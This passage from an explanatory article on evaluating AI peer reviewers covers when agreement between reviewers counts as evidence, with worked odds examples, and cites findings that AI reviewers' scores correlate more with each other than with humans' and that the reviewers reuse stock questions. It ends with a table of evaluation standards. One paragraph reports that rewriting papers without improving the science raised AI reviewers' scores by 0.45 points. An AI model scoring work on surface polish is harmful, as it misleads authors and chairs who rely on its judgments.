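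Agreement is good evidence only if the second reviewer is much less likely to repeat a wrong concern than a correct one:

odds of being correct after agreement = odds before × P(second reviewer raises it if correct) / P(second reviewer raises it if wrong)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of a reviewer's concerns are correct. If a second reviewer would raise 30% of the correct concerns and 5% of the wrong ones, a concern they both raise has a 96% chance of being correct, because the second reviewer is six times as likely to raise a correct concern as a wrong one. Two similar models might instead share 60% of their correct concerns and 40% of their wrong ones. That ratio is only 1.5, so a shared concern has an 86% chance of being correct. In the study by Kim and colleagues, even a match with a human was associated with a rise only from 82% to 84%.

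Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the same pattern in scores. On 60 ICLR 2026 papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. One built on Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. When two AI reviewers agree because they ask every author the same question, their agreement is not evidence about the paper.

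Different AI reviewers can be misled in the same way. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. If three AI reviewers share a concern, it is sensible to check that concern first, but their agreement doesn't show that it is right.

### Choosing a standard

Expert ratings are the most direct test of whether concerns are right, but they took about three hours per paper in the study by Kim and colleagues. A faster option is to match all the concerns automatically and have experts rate a random sample of the unmatched ones. With 100 rated concerns, a result near 82% has a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat more if many of the concerns come from the same papers. Checking a sample of matched concerns also makes sense, since those can be wrong too.

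The right standard depends on what the AI reviewer is for. An area chair, for instance, needs to know which concerns should affect the decision, so how the reviewer weighs each concern matters more than it would in a tool that only looks for errors.

| Purpose | Standard of truth | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions | The venue's decisions, with a second committee's decisions as the human baseline | Stratified accuracy; share of the system's top-ranked papers that the venue accepted; stability across runs |
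| Advising authors | Ratings by experts in the subfield | Share of concerns that are correct, significant and well supported; number of such concerns per paper; concern recall beside a human baseline |
| Helping an area chair | The area chair's reasons, plus expert checks of unmatched concerns with a decisive flag | Share of decisive blockers found and flagged; false decisive rate; false flags per accepted paper |
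| Finding errors | Planted errors, plus expert checks of any other errors reported | Share found, by type of error; false alarms on unaltered papers |
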